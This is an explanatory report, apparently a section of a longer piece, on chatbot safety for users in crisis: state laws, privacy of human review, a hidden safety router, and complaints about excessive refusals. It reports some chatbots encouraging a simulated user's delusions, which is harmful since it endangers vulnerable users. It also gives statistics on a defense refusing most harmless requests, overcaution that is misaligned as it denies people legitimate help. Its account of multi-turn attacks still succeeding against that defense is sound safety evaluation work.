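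In the study with the simulated delusional user, Claude and a newer ChatGPT model discouraged the delusions, while Grok and Gemini encouraged them. The study is a better way to compare companies than their own reports. Adler has pointed out that companies are more inclined to publish results that reflect well on them, according to Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on violence prevention, in early 2027.

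### Legal duties

Some American states now require chatbot operators to respond to certain warning signs. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators of AI companions to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and that procedure must also include crisis referrals. The California law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so it may cover some general chatbots too.

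Illinois instead requires a licensed professional to review and approve any therapeutic recommendation from an AI system. Naked Capitalism's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health* (2025) points out that most people who turn to AI for emotional support use general chatbots, outside the clinics and therapy products the law addresses.

None of these three laws requires stronger measures as warning signs accumulate. A company could comply by showing a hotline number every time one appears, which is roughly what OpenAI says ChatGPT did for Adam Raine. The lawsuits may create a broader duty if courts decide that a product without such measures is defective.

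### The privacy objection

Most people don't expect a company's staff to read what they tell a chatbot. When OpenAI explained in 2025 that it sends some conversations to human reviewers, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* emphasized that users' words could end up with the police. People who fear this may avoid discussing violent thoughts at all, including with a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help. Stored histories make this worse because they give the company more to read, hand over or lose.

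OpenAI says it reviews a limited subset of cases and treats threats to others differently from self-harm. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, reviewers trained in OpenAI's usage policies examine the flagged conversations before the company contacts anyone. Reviewing only some cases limits the intrusion, but automatic monitors still have to process everyone's messages to find them.

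Stored conversations can also protect users. Adler could show what ChatGPT had told Brooks only because the transcripts still existed. In the Raine case, both sides rely on the chat history, the family for its account of the flags and OpenAI for its claim about directing Adam to help. If a company deleted everything, a user with a complaint would have little evidence. A reasonable compromise is to let users keep their own transcripts as evidence, while the company deletes its risk scores on a fixed schedule and records which employees have opened a conversation.

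### The complaint about excessive refusals

Stricter responses also make chatbots less useful, and users complain. In February 2025, OpenAI relaxed ChatGPT's content rules after complaints that they prevented discussion of sex and violence in some contexts, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. By October 2026, it was adding restrictions again. ChatGPT will now give less detail about past mass attacks, even if the information is available elsewhere online. This applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so a historian studying an attack will get the same limited answer as someone planning to copy it.

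Users also object to interventions they didn't ask for and can't see. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* criticizes OpenAI for moving chats to another model after harmless emotional messages. In one example, the user had only told the chatbot that something was welcome. The analysis infers the reason for the switch from the outside, so its account of how the router works is partly guesswork. Still, telling users about the switch would answer part of the complaint with little downside.

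Refusing more requests doesn't necessarily make a system safer. Ma and colleagues tested SAGE, a defense designed for single requests, by applying it at every turn of a conversation. With the chat model Qwen2.5-7B, it refused 61.2% of harmless requests on a test of excessive caution, but one type of multi-turn attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. With Llama-3-8B, it stopped most of those attacks but refused 99.6% of the harmless requests. An operator therefore can't assume that a system is stopping attacks because innocent users complain about refusals.

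Better instructions for the judge that rates each request can reduce refusals of harmless requests. Ma and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the judge paid more attention to a request's structure and less to individual words. With the best version, the protected Qwen model refused 12.4% of the harmless requests, about a fifth of the rate with SAGE. A company would also need to count how many harmless conversations end in a refusal, a closed chat or a suspended account.
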